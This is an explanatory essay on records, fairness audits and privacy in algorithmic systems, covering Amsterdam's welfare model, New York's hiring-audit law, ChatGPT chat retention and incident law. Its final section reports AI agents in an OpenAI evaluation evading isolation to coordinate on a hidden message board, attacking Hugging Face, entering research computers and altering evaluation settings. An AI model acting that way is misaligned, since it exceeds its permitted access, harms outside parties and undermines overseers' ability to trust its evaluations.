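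One of their examples is office attendance. An employer that wants staff in the office needs a version of attendance that software can check, such as a badge tap at the door. Some employees then took up "coffee badging", which means tapping in, staying briefly and going home. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours, so it also had to track when people left. Something similar could happen at the hospital if receptionists had to pick a reason for every cancellation from a list. Busy receptionists might always pick the first one, which would make the log complete but not very useful.

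To look for such effects, the researchers recruited 400 people with experience in software development through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They kept those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems, until they had 100 respondents. These came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

| What respondents reported | Share (%) |
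|---|---|
| The organisation records information about its system automatically | 87 |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve the system | 74 |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| It keeps records to comply with laws or regulations | 31 |
| Employees have resisted or evaded record-keeping | 23 |
| Employees changed their behaviour after record-keeping began | 22 |
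| Re-use of the recorded data is a concern | 18 |
| The organisation has to record things it would rather not | 16 |

Some respondents described employees who became depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Another had seen people change data in bulk to meet their targets and change it back after the audit. That is the clearest support for the thesis, because the audit itself led people to falsify the record. But 58 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were good. Several said staff had become more careful.

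The privacy figures also concern people outside the organisation. Forty-one per cent of respondents said their organisation recorded information about users, 29 per cent about other organisations' employees, and 9 per cent about other people affected by the system's results. The benefits claimants would belong to the last group. The low figure could mean that organisations respect these people's privacy, or that there is no record to help them when something goes wrong.

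The survey is weaker evidence that accountability rules cause surveillance. Chappidi and colleagues count any record that helps someone give an account of the system, even to their own manager, as serving accountability, so the 47 per cent may include many companies that set out to monitor their staff. A better test would be whether managers later used legally required records against employees. The sample was also not random, and each answer is one person's impression of an organisation. Even in a random sample of 100, a figure of 23 per cent would have a margin of error of about eight points.

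### What the logs contain

*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined code and also asked people about it. The sample was 85 public GitHub projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security, so their developers had presumably thought about these issues more than most.

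The projects contained 2,937 relevant logging statements, which are lines of code that write something to a log. The researchers classified a random sample of 340:

| What the statement recorded | Number |
|---|---|
| No measurement, mostly debugging messages | 249 |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 48 |
| Performance, such as accuracy | 17 |
| The model's weights | 15 |
| Unclear | 11 |

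They found no category of statements that recorded a fairness measure or a privacy budget. An auditor would have to look elsewhere to learn whether a model's error rates differed between groups, or how much noise was added to protect its training data.

This is consistent with the finding that most organisations keep automatic records, but it casts doubt on how useful those records are. Only 15 per cent of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents thought their organisation was failing to record something it should or would prefer to. People may be satisfied with their logs because they use them to fix faults, and a log can work well for that without helping an auditor.

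A sample of 340 could miss a rare practice. Finding no examples is compatible with a true rate of just under 1 per cent, or about 25 statements across all the projects. Only 14 projects used the fairness functions, and a company might keep its fairness results in a separate report.

Foalem and colleagues also report that 89 per cent of the calls to these libraries concerned privacy and 2 per cent concerned fairness. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because one project can call the same function hundreds of times. Explainability functions appeared in 47 projects, privacy functions in 26 and fairness functions in 14. The team also emailed 2,735 contributors, but only 22 replied, most of them researchers. One respondent wrote that their logging supported responsible AI "in no way", because there was no commitment from leadership.

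### What alignment papers specify

A record can show whether a system met a standard only if someone has stated the standard. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) examines how often alignment researchers state their standards. It uses "sociotechnical alignment" to mean making a model's behaviour socially desirable, a narrower sense that mostly leaves out the organisations around the model.

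They selected papers from the ACL Anthology, an online library of research on language processing, in three steps:

1. They began with 37,260 entries published between 2022 and 5 August 2025, and kept 1,089 that contained at least two of seven search terms, such as "align", "moral" and "prefer".
2. Software sorted these papers by topic. The researchers dropped topics such as medicine and code generation, which left 790.
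3. Three master's students read the titles and abstracts. They judged that 497 papers were about alignment and that 291 of those had a social side. Leaving out ten that involved images or other media gave the final 281.

The students also labelled what each paper was trying to align, and could give a paper several labels. The most common label was "underspecified", given to 69 papers whose abstracts did not make the target clear. Safety came next with 62, followed by culture with 33, social and demographic characteristics with 32, and personalisation with 31. Bias and fairness had 19.

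Safety was therefore the most common stated target, though it appeared in fewer than a quarter of the papers. Its lead depends on how the papers are counted. When Dönmez and Falenska used software to group the same abstracts by vocabulary, they found 45 papers on bias and stereotypes and 32 on safety.

The count of unspecified targets has a similar weakness, because a paper with a vague abstract may define its target later in the text. The students practised on 100 papers and by the end agreed fairly well on which were about alignment and which had a social side. Their agreement averaged 0.80 on the first question and 0.73 on the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Dönmez and Falenska report no agreement score for the target labels.

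The researchers read beyond the abstracts of all the papers on values, morals and culture, and of selected papers on other topics. They found that authors often failed to define whose judgments mattered or explain why those were the right people to ask. Safety papers, for example, often took their standards from existing datasets without checking whether they suited a different population. The researchers based this finding on their own judgment from reading and gave no count.

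Suppose a paper reports that people preferred how a new model replied to benefits claimants, but doesn't say who those people were. If they were claimants, the result suggests that the replies are helpful, but if they were caseworkers, it may only mean that the replies lead to fewer follow-up letters.

The review covers English-language publications from one field up to August 2025. Its search terms did not include "fairness", "privacy" or "accountability", so it probably missed many papers on those subjects that do not use alignment vocabulary. The figure of 19 is therefore a poor measure of how much fairness research exists. The search term "sociotech" appeared in only four abstracts and no titles in the library, although the search may have missed the hyphenated spelling.

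### Why teams lack demographic data

Even a team with a clear fairness standard may not know which people belong to which group. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations who worked on algorithmic fairness or on the rules for using personal data. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Methods such as FARO, which need a group label for each rater, are of little use to a team without that data.

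The companies usually had data on age and gender. Few had data on race, except in employment, health care and some financial services. One interviewee said that whenever the team presented an assessment, people asked, "Where's race?" Another said their team gave priority to gender because they could act on it. A company can therefore test thoroughly for one kind of bias because it has the data, and leave a more harmful kind untested.

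Privacy law was one reason for the gap, but interviewees also described lawyers who worried about what a test might find. A company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to correct it may be easier to sue than one that never looked. Others feared bad publicity, since users who already distrust a company may wonder why it asks about their race. Some fairness teams found a problem affecting a particular group, and the policy team then asked why they were testing for it when no policy covered it.

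Rules on data collection shape how American lenders test for discrimination. Lenders must collect demographic data for mortgages but are nearly barred from collecting it for other credit products, although discrimination is illegal in both. For these other products, compliance teams estimate each customer's race from surname and address, test finished models, and return any that discriminate to the engineers. The engineers never see the data, which makes it harder for them to cheat on the test but also harder to learn why a model failed.

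One health care team's model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. The team traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language information about the infection, which adjusting the model would not have supplied. If someone had deleted the language field to make the model "fair", the team might never have found this cause.

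Most interviewees worked at technology companies in the United States, and the researchers found many of them through their own contacts. People who agree to talk for an hour about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The interviews can show that these obstacles exist and how they work, but not how common each one is. They also predate today's chat assistants and the European Union's AI Act.

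### What European law now allows

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. These include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not age or gender. Andrus and colleagues found the same division in the data that companies held. Few interviewees thought the GDPR made it impossible to collect special-category data, but many said the general practice was to avoid the risk.

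One exception in Article 9 covers uses that a law permits because of a substantial public interest. The AI Act originally gave such permission in Article 10(5), but only to providers of high-risk systems. The benefits agency is a deployer, so it could not have relied on Article 10(5) to check whether its own use of the model harmed disabled claimants.

The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, widened the permission. Under *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, the permission now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union's reason was that harmful biases can also come from a deployer's actions or from systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that score permit applications. It also wanted the permission available before the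 high-risk duties begin in December 2027, so that providers could prepare.

The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for a narrow scope and a test of strict necessity. The final text requires strict necessity throughout. An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must also limit re-use, replace names with codes or take similar precautions, control and document access, and record why it needed the data. The agency could probably meet the first of these conditions, because it could use invented claims to test whether the model reacts to the word "wheelchair", but not to find out how many disabled people have wrongly lost their payments.

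The article states that it creates no obligation for the newly included organisations to look for bias, so an agency that would prefer not to know can still decline to check. The permission may reassure cautious lawyers, but it does not address the fear of what a test might find. It also does not make claimants answer questions about their health.

A separate proposal would change the GDPR itself. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*), but the proposal was not yet law in mid-November.

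### Measuring a gap without reliable labels

Teams without demographic data have three main alternatives: infer who belongs to a group, ask people to volunteer the information, or have a trusted outside body hold it. Andrus and colleagues report what practitioners think of these methods but not how accurate the methods are. The earlier benefits example can show how the first two might go wrong.

In that example, the model wrongly flagged 100 of the 500 disabled claimants with correct claims and 40 of the 800 others. The table compares what the agency would measure with accurate records and in three hypothetical cases where it has none:

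| How the agency learns who is disabled | Disabled claimants wrongly flagged (%) | Others wrongly flagged (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records | 20.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Inference, with errors unrelated to flags | 15.7 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Inference, with errors related to flags | 25.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Voluntary answers, with flagged people answering less often | 9.1 | 2.1 | 7.0 |

In both **Inference** rows, the software labels 80 per cent of each group correctly. In the first row, the mistakes are random, which mixes the two groups and hides almost half the gap. In the second, the software labels people with thick files as disabled, and the model also tends to flag thick files. All 140 wrongly flagged people therefore end up in the "disabled" group, and the gap looks much too large. The agency could not tell from the 80 per cent accuracy figure which of these had happened.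 It would have to check the labels against a sample of claimants whose status it knew, including some with flags and some without.

Many practitioners therefore treat a substitute measure as a weak signal. They take a large gap as a reason to investigate, but do not draw firm conclusions from it about the group itself. They should be equally careful with a small gap, since random errors in the measure can make a serious gap look minor.

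The privacy risk is that the agency creates a file of guesses about people's health that they never agreed to and may not know about. A wrong guess could also do harm if a caseworker saw it. One interviewee said it was unclear under some laws whether a company had to show people what it had inferred about them, which may discourage companies from making such inferences. Estimating only the share of disabled people in a whole dataset would be less intrusive, but it would not show whom the model had flagged. In a few cases, a guess is the right measurement. If the worry is that caseworkers treat people with foreign-sounding names worse, how a name sounds to the caseworker is the relevant thing to measure.

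Voluntary disclosure avoids secret guesses, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. In the table, half of the unflagged claimants answer but only a fifth of the wrongly flagged do, perhaps because they no longer trust the agency. This difference in response rates hides more than half the gap, even though every answer is true. The agency could ask before the model screens a claim, so that a flag could not affect who answers, but some claimants might then fear that their answer would affect the decision.

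American lenders can run optional surveys for some products, but one interviewee said that very few customers respond. When a social media company asked its users whether they would share more about themselves, they wanted to know what the company would then stop showing them. An interviewee in health care compared giving such data to donating blood, which takes effort but serves a purpose people understand. That comparison works only if the organisation uses the data for the stated purpose, and a few interviewees doubted that their own employers would.

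Answers can also be hard to interpret. At one company, the gender category "unknown" included both people who had explicitly declined to give their gender and people who had simply not provided it.

A trusted third party could produce the figures in the table's first row if claimants gave it accurate information. The agency would send it a list of flags labelled with code numbers, and the third party would match them to the claimants' answers and return only the totals. The agency would not learn who was disabled, but the third party would hold a great deal of information about claimants and become a target for attackers. Totals can also reveal an individual's result, for example when a district has only one blind claimant.

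Article 4a bans access by other parties, which makes this arrangement harder because an agency that already holds disability records could not use the article to pass them on. It is less clear whether a contractor working on the agency's instructions counts as another party. The third party could instead collect the information directly from claimants with their consent, a separate legal basis, but it would face the same problem of people not answering.

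A third party would also have to decide which groups to compare. Andrus and colleagues calculate that five attributes with four options each produce 1,024 combinations. With 1,300 correct claims, there is on average little more than one person per combination, so somebody has to choose a few groups and leave out the rest. One interviewee said that almost nobody at their company felt they had the authority to make that choice, and an outside body may have even less authority.

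## What happened when constraints met deployed systems

Amsterdam's experience closely resembles the benefits agency in the earlier examples. The city spent years building a model to screen welfare applications, then abandoned it. It let reporters examine the model and its results, so outsiders know more than usual about what went wrong.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the file to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser interviewed for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports worked on the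 story together.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace caseworkers' initial review of applications. It wanted the model to flag fewer applications, find problems in a larger share of those it flagged, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

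The city then had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants (%) | Non-Dutch applicants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6 | 33.3 |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7 | 17.7 |
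| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9 | 43.9 |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

That choice was more lenient than it looks. The figures imply that 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. The city would have met its standard exactly by reducing the share of all non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7 per cent. Even then, 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would have faced an investigation, compared with 26 per cent of their Dutch counterparts. The calculation also treats the city's labels as correct, although the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

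In 2022 the city tested the model on about eleven months of recent applications, and investigators checked its flags without any consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found they had roughly the opposite bias, being more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

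The developers responded by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose files had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model could learn between files that deserved investigation and whatever set non-Western applicants apart in the data. The two groups' shares of wrongful flags became almost equal. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between the two groups in how often flags were wrong had grown, and so had the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked its results for parents.

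The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, had already objected. It persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it advised the city to stop the project altogether. It argued that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, and the city went ahead.

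In 2023 the model screened nearly 1,600 live applications. Investigations went up, and according to the reporters, the model was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation. It was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The city gives a more favourable account on its research website, openresearch.amsterdam, stating that the model appeared to outperform the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

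Investigations probably rose because the threshold suited the training data but was too low for the public. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The threshold would have been easy to raise.

The comparison with caseworkers is harder to settle. The joint story says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse's methodology says the model replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the methodology is right, both accounts of the model's performance rest on comparing different applications from different periods.

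The new bias may also have been partly chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent higher rate for women would be a difference of 2.2 percentage points, or about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. If it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the men, the difference would be 2.8 standard errors, and chance would be a much less likely explanation. "Inconclusive" may therefore have been a fair description of the result, but an inconclusive result could not justify continuing.

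In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Members of the team had wanted another year to improve the model.

The design failed by the city's own standard because the equality it achieved on past applications did not hold for new applicants. The city itself did better, ending the pilot after 1,600 applications, whereas an earlier national system for policing childcare benefits had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents over six years. But the city's elected council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and Groot Wassink reached the same conclusion as the Participation Council 20 months after it gave its advice.

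He stopped Smart Check because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. No screening method could meet that standard, and the caseworkers had done badly on a much easier one. The city still went back to them, and by mid-2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. Stopping the model was reasonable because it offered no clear benefit to justify the risk, but leaving the old process unchanged is harder to defend.

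A higher threshold and a longer trial might have produced a different result in Amsterdam, so its experience doesn't prove that a fair welfare model is impossible. But better figures might not have won over the people the model screened. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports research in which even a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in such systems only slightly.

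### New York City's hiring law

Amsterdam chose its own fairness standard and listed Smart Check on a public register. In New York City, employers must by law test their hiring software for bias, but they largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software.

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have it tested every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

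A ratio of 0.75 is below the "four-fifths" guideline in federal employment practice, but Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish the ratio and sets no minimum. An employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although someone might sue it under another law. The law's supporters hoped that publicity would let applicants avoid unfair tools and push employers towards better ones.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave auditors largely free to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose the choice.

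The biggest gap is in the definition of a covered tool. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgment. Suppose two companies rent the same program. One gives its score 40 per cent of the weight in a hiring decision, and interviews and experience 30 per cent each. The other gives interviews 34 per cent, and the score and experience 33 per cent each. Only the first company needs an audit. Applicants cannot see the weights, and the second company could change them without changing the software.

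For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues trained 155 students to act like job seekers and assigned them 391 employers. A few months after the law took effect, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and job listings for an audit report and a notice to candidates.

| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
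| Not listing jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues explain why their results don't show that about 95 per cent of employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such tools, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool was not covered, or might have posted the report where the students failed to find it. They call this situation, in which outsiders can identify only the employers that comply, "null compliance".

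Of the 267 employers with New York jobs, 14 published an audit, but the compliance rate is very uncertain because it depends on how many used covered tools. If a fifth did, or about 53 employers, the rate was 26 per cent. If four-fifths did, it was under 7 per cent, and if only those 14 did, it was 100 per cent.

When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. That is a real effect of the law, but we can't know from the study whether the company's applicants were better off with its human recruiters.

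The published results are equally hard to interpret. The reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. The tools may be fair by this measure, or employers with bad results may have kept them private, since a poor ratio could become evidence in a discrimination suit. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and Wright and colleagues point out that lawsuits can cost much more.

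The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice emailed afterwards. But later evidence suggests that publishing audits remained uncommon. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, for a total of 44 reports.

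Enforcement depended on complaints, which made the problem worse. Candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and an employer that decides the law doesn't apply won't send the notice that would tell them. Those who did want to complain had trouble doing so. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law in its first two years. When auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

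The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Employers' discretion did not cause this part of the failure, because these companies had accepted that the law applied and had published their reports. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of the recommendations.

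The department has since become more assertive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

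More inspectors could correct bad audit reports and route complaints properly, but they would still struggle to find an employer that had decided, without telling anyone, that the definition did not cover it. One remedy would be to require every employer that uses scoring software in hiring to register it. Employers that consider their software exempt would also have to state how much weight it carries. Inspectors could then recognise a failure to register as a violation and investigate false statements.

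### ChatGPT's chat records

A court can also override a privacy constraint after a company has adopted it. OpenAI's policy was to erase chats from its systems within 30 days of a user deleting them. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its journalism. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge at the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to keep the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion.

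The order covered most consumers and many business customers, but not those using ChatGPT Enterprise or those with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the records it had already set aside.

By November 2025 the dispute had moved on to who could read the chat logs. That month Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it a sample of 20 million chats, with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the chats had nothing to do with the case, and proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant ones. Wang declined to reconsider, and District Judge Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality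 rules gave users enough protection, and that the law did not oblige Wang to choose the least intrusive option.

OpenAI's own figure partly supports both sides. If one chat in 10,000 is relevant, the sample of 20 million contains about 2,000 relevant chats and 19,998,000 others. A sample of 20,000 would protect the privacy of nearly all the users whose chats are irrelevant, but it would contain only about two relevant chats, too few to measure anything. The judges also accepted that chats which reproduce no journalism could matter, because they bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

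Removing names and addresses offers limited protection when people describe their lives in detail, as the software engineer with Parkinson's disease did in Cho and Sun's example. People who deleted chats in 2025 had not agreed to become part of a copyright case. Customers with a no-storage agreement were unaffected because their chats were never stored, which protects people more reliably than a promise to delete them.

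Anthropic has tried to learn from chats without having people read them. Its system Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model writes a general description of each remaining group.
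4. Another model checks the descriptions for private information before staff see them.

Clio lets Anthropic's staff learn, without seeing anyone's code, that many people use Claude to debug websites, for example. The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with about 5 per cent for guessing. They also looked for private details at each stage and found that very little private information remained at the end.

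These test results do not guarantee privacy. Artificial conversations may be tidier than real ones, which often wander between topics. Clio also has no privacy budget, and each safeguard depends on a language model following instructions or on a minimum group size. In 2025, researchers at Google presented Urania, a similar system that adds differential privacy.

Clio could not have settled the newspaper's case. If it misplaced 6 per cent of 20 million chats, or 1.2 million, and only one in a thousand of those landed in a group for reproduced news articles, they would add 1,200 false cases to the 2,000 real ones. The minimum group size, which protects people's identities, could also remove a harm that affected 40 people from the results. The newspaper would also have had to trust its opponent to run the analysis.

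The Amsterdam investigation used a method between these two extremes. European data protection law prevented the city from giving reporters individual records, so the reporters wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned totals for eight demographic groups, as Lighthouse Reports explains. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this was the first arrangement of its kind, as far as the reporters knew. The arrangement still relied on the city's honesty, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A court could reduce that reliance by appointing a neutral expert to run the tests.

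### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI, which was supposed to isolate them from one another. METR, the independent evaluator, published a brief investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than stealing the answers.

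This fairly full reconstruction was possible because the agents left a record of their messages and reasoning. The finding about motive is less certain than the counts, since a model's written reasoning can omit things. In a statement that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, OpenAI also disclosed that on 19 July five agents gained access to its research computers and changed evaluation settings. Investigators of such an incident have to establish that the agents could not also have changed the logs.

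METR can publish findings, but it cannot compel OpenAI to answer for them. Laws on reporting AI incidents offer little help because their definitions fit this incident poorly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares those definitions. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" mainly requires harm that has already happened, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights.

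California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report to the state within 15 days. Three require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to test hacking, but presumably not secret coordination or an attack on another company, so lawyers could argue for or against applying the exclusion.

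Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The break-in was more than a near miss for Hugging Face, but it was less severe than the catastrophes SB 53 mainly addresses. A near-miss reporting system would collect early warnings of this kind, and OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot".

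California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards and that the attack was a foreseeable result, the Los Angeles Times reported. The defendant is the company, not the agents or the employees who set up the evaluation. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

The case may depend on a different kind of evidence from METR's. Logs of the agents' actions can show that 700 of them joined an attack, but foreseeability concerns what people at OpenAI knew beforehand: whether agents had escaped their limits in earlier tests, who was told, and who decided that the isolation was good enough. If anyone at the company recorded this, it would be in test reports, emails and approvals.
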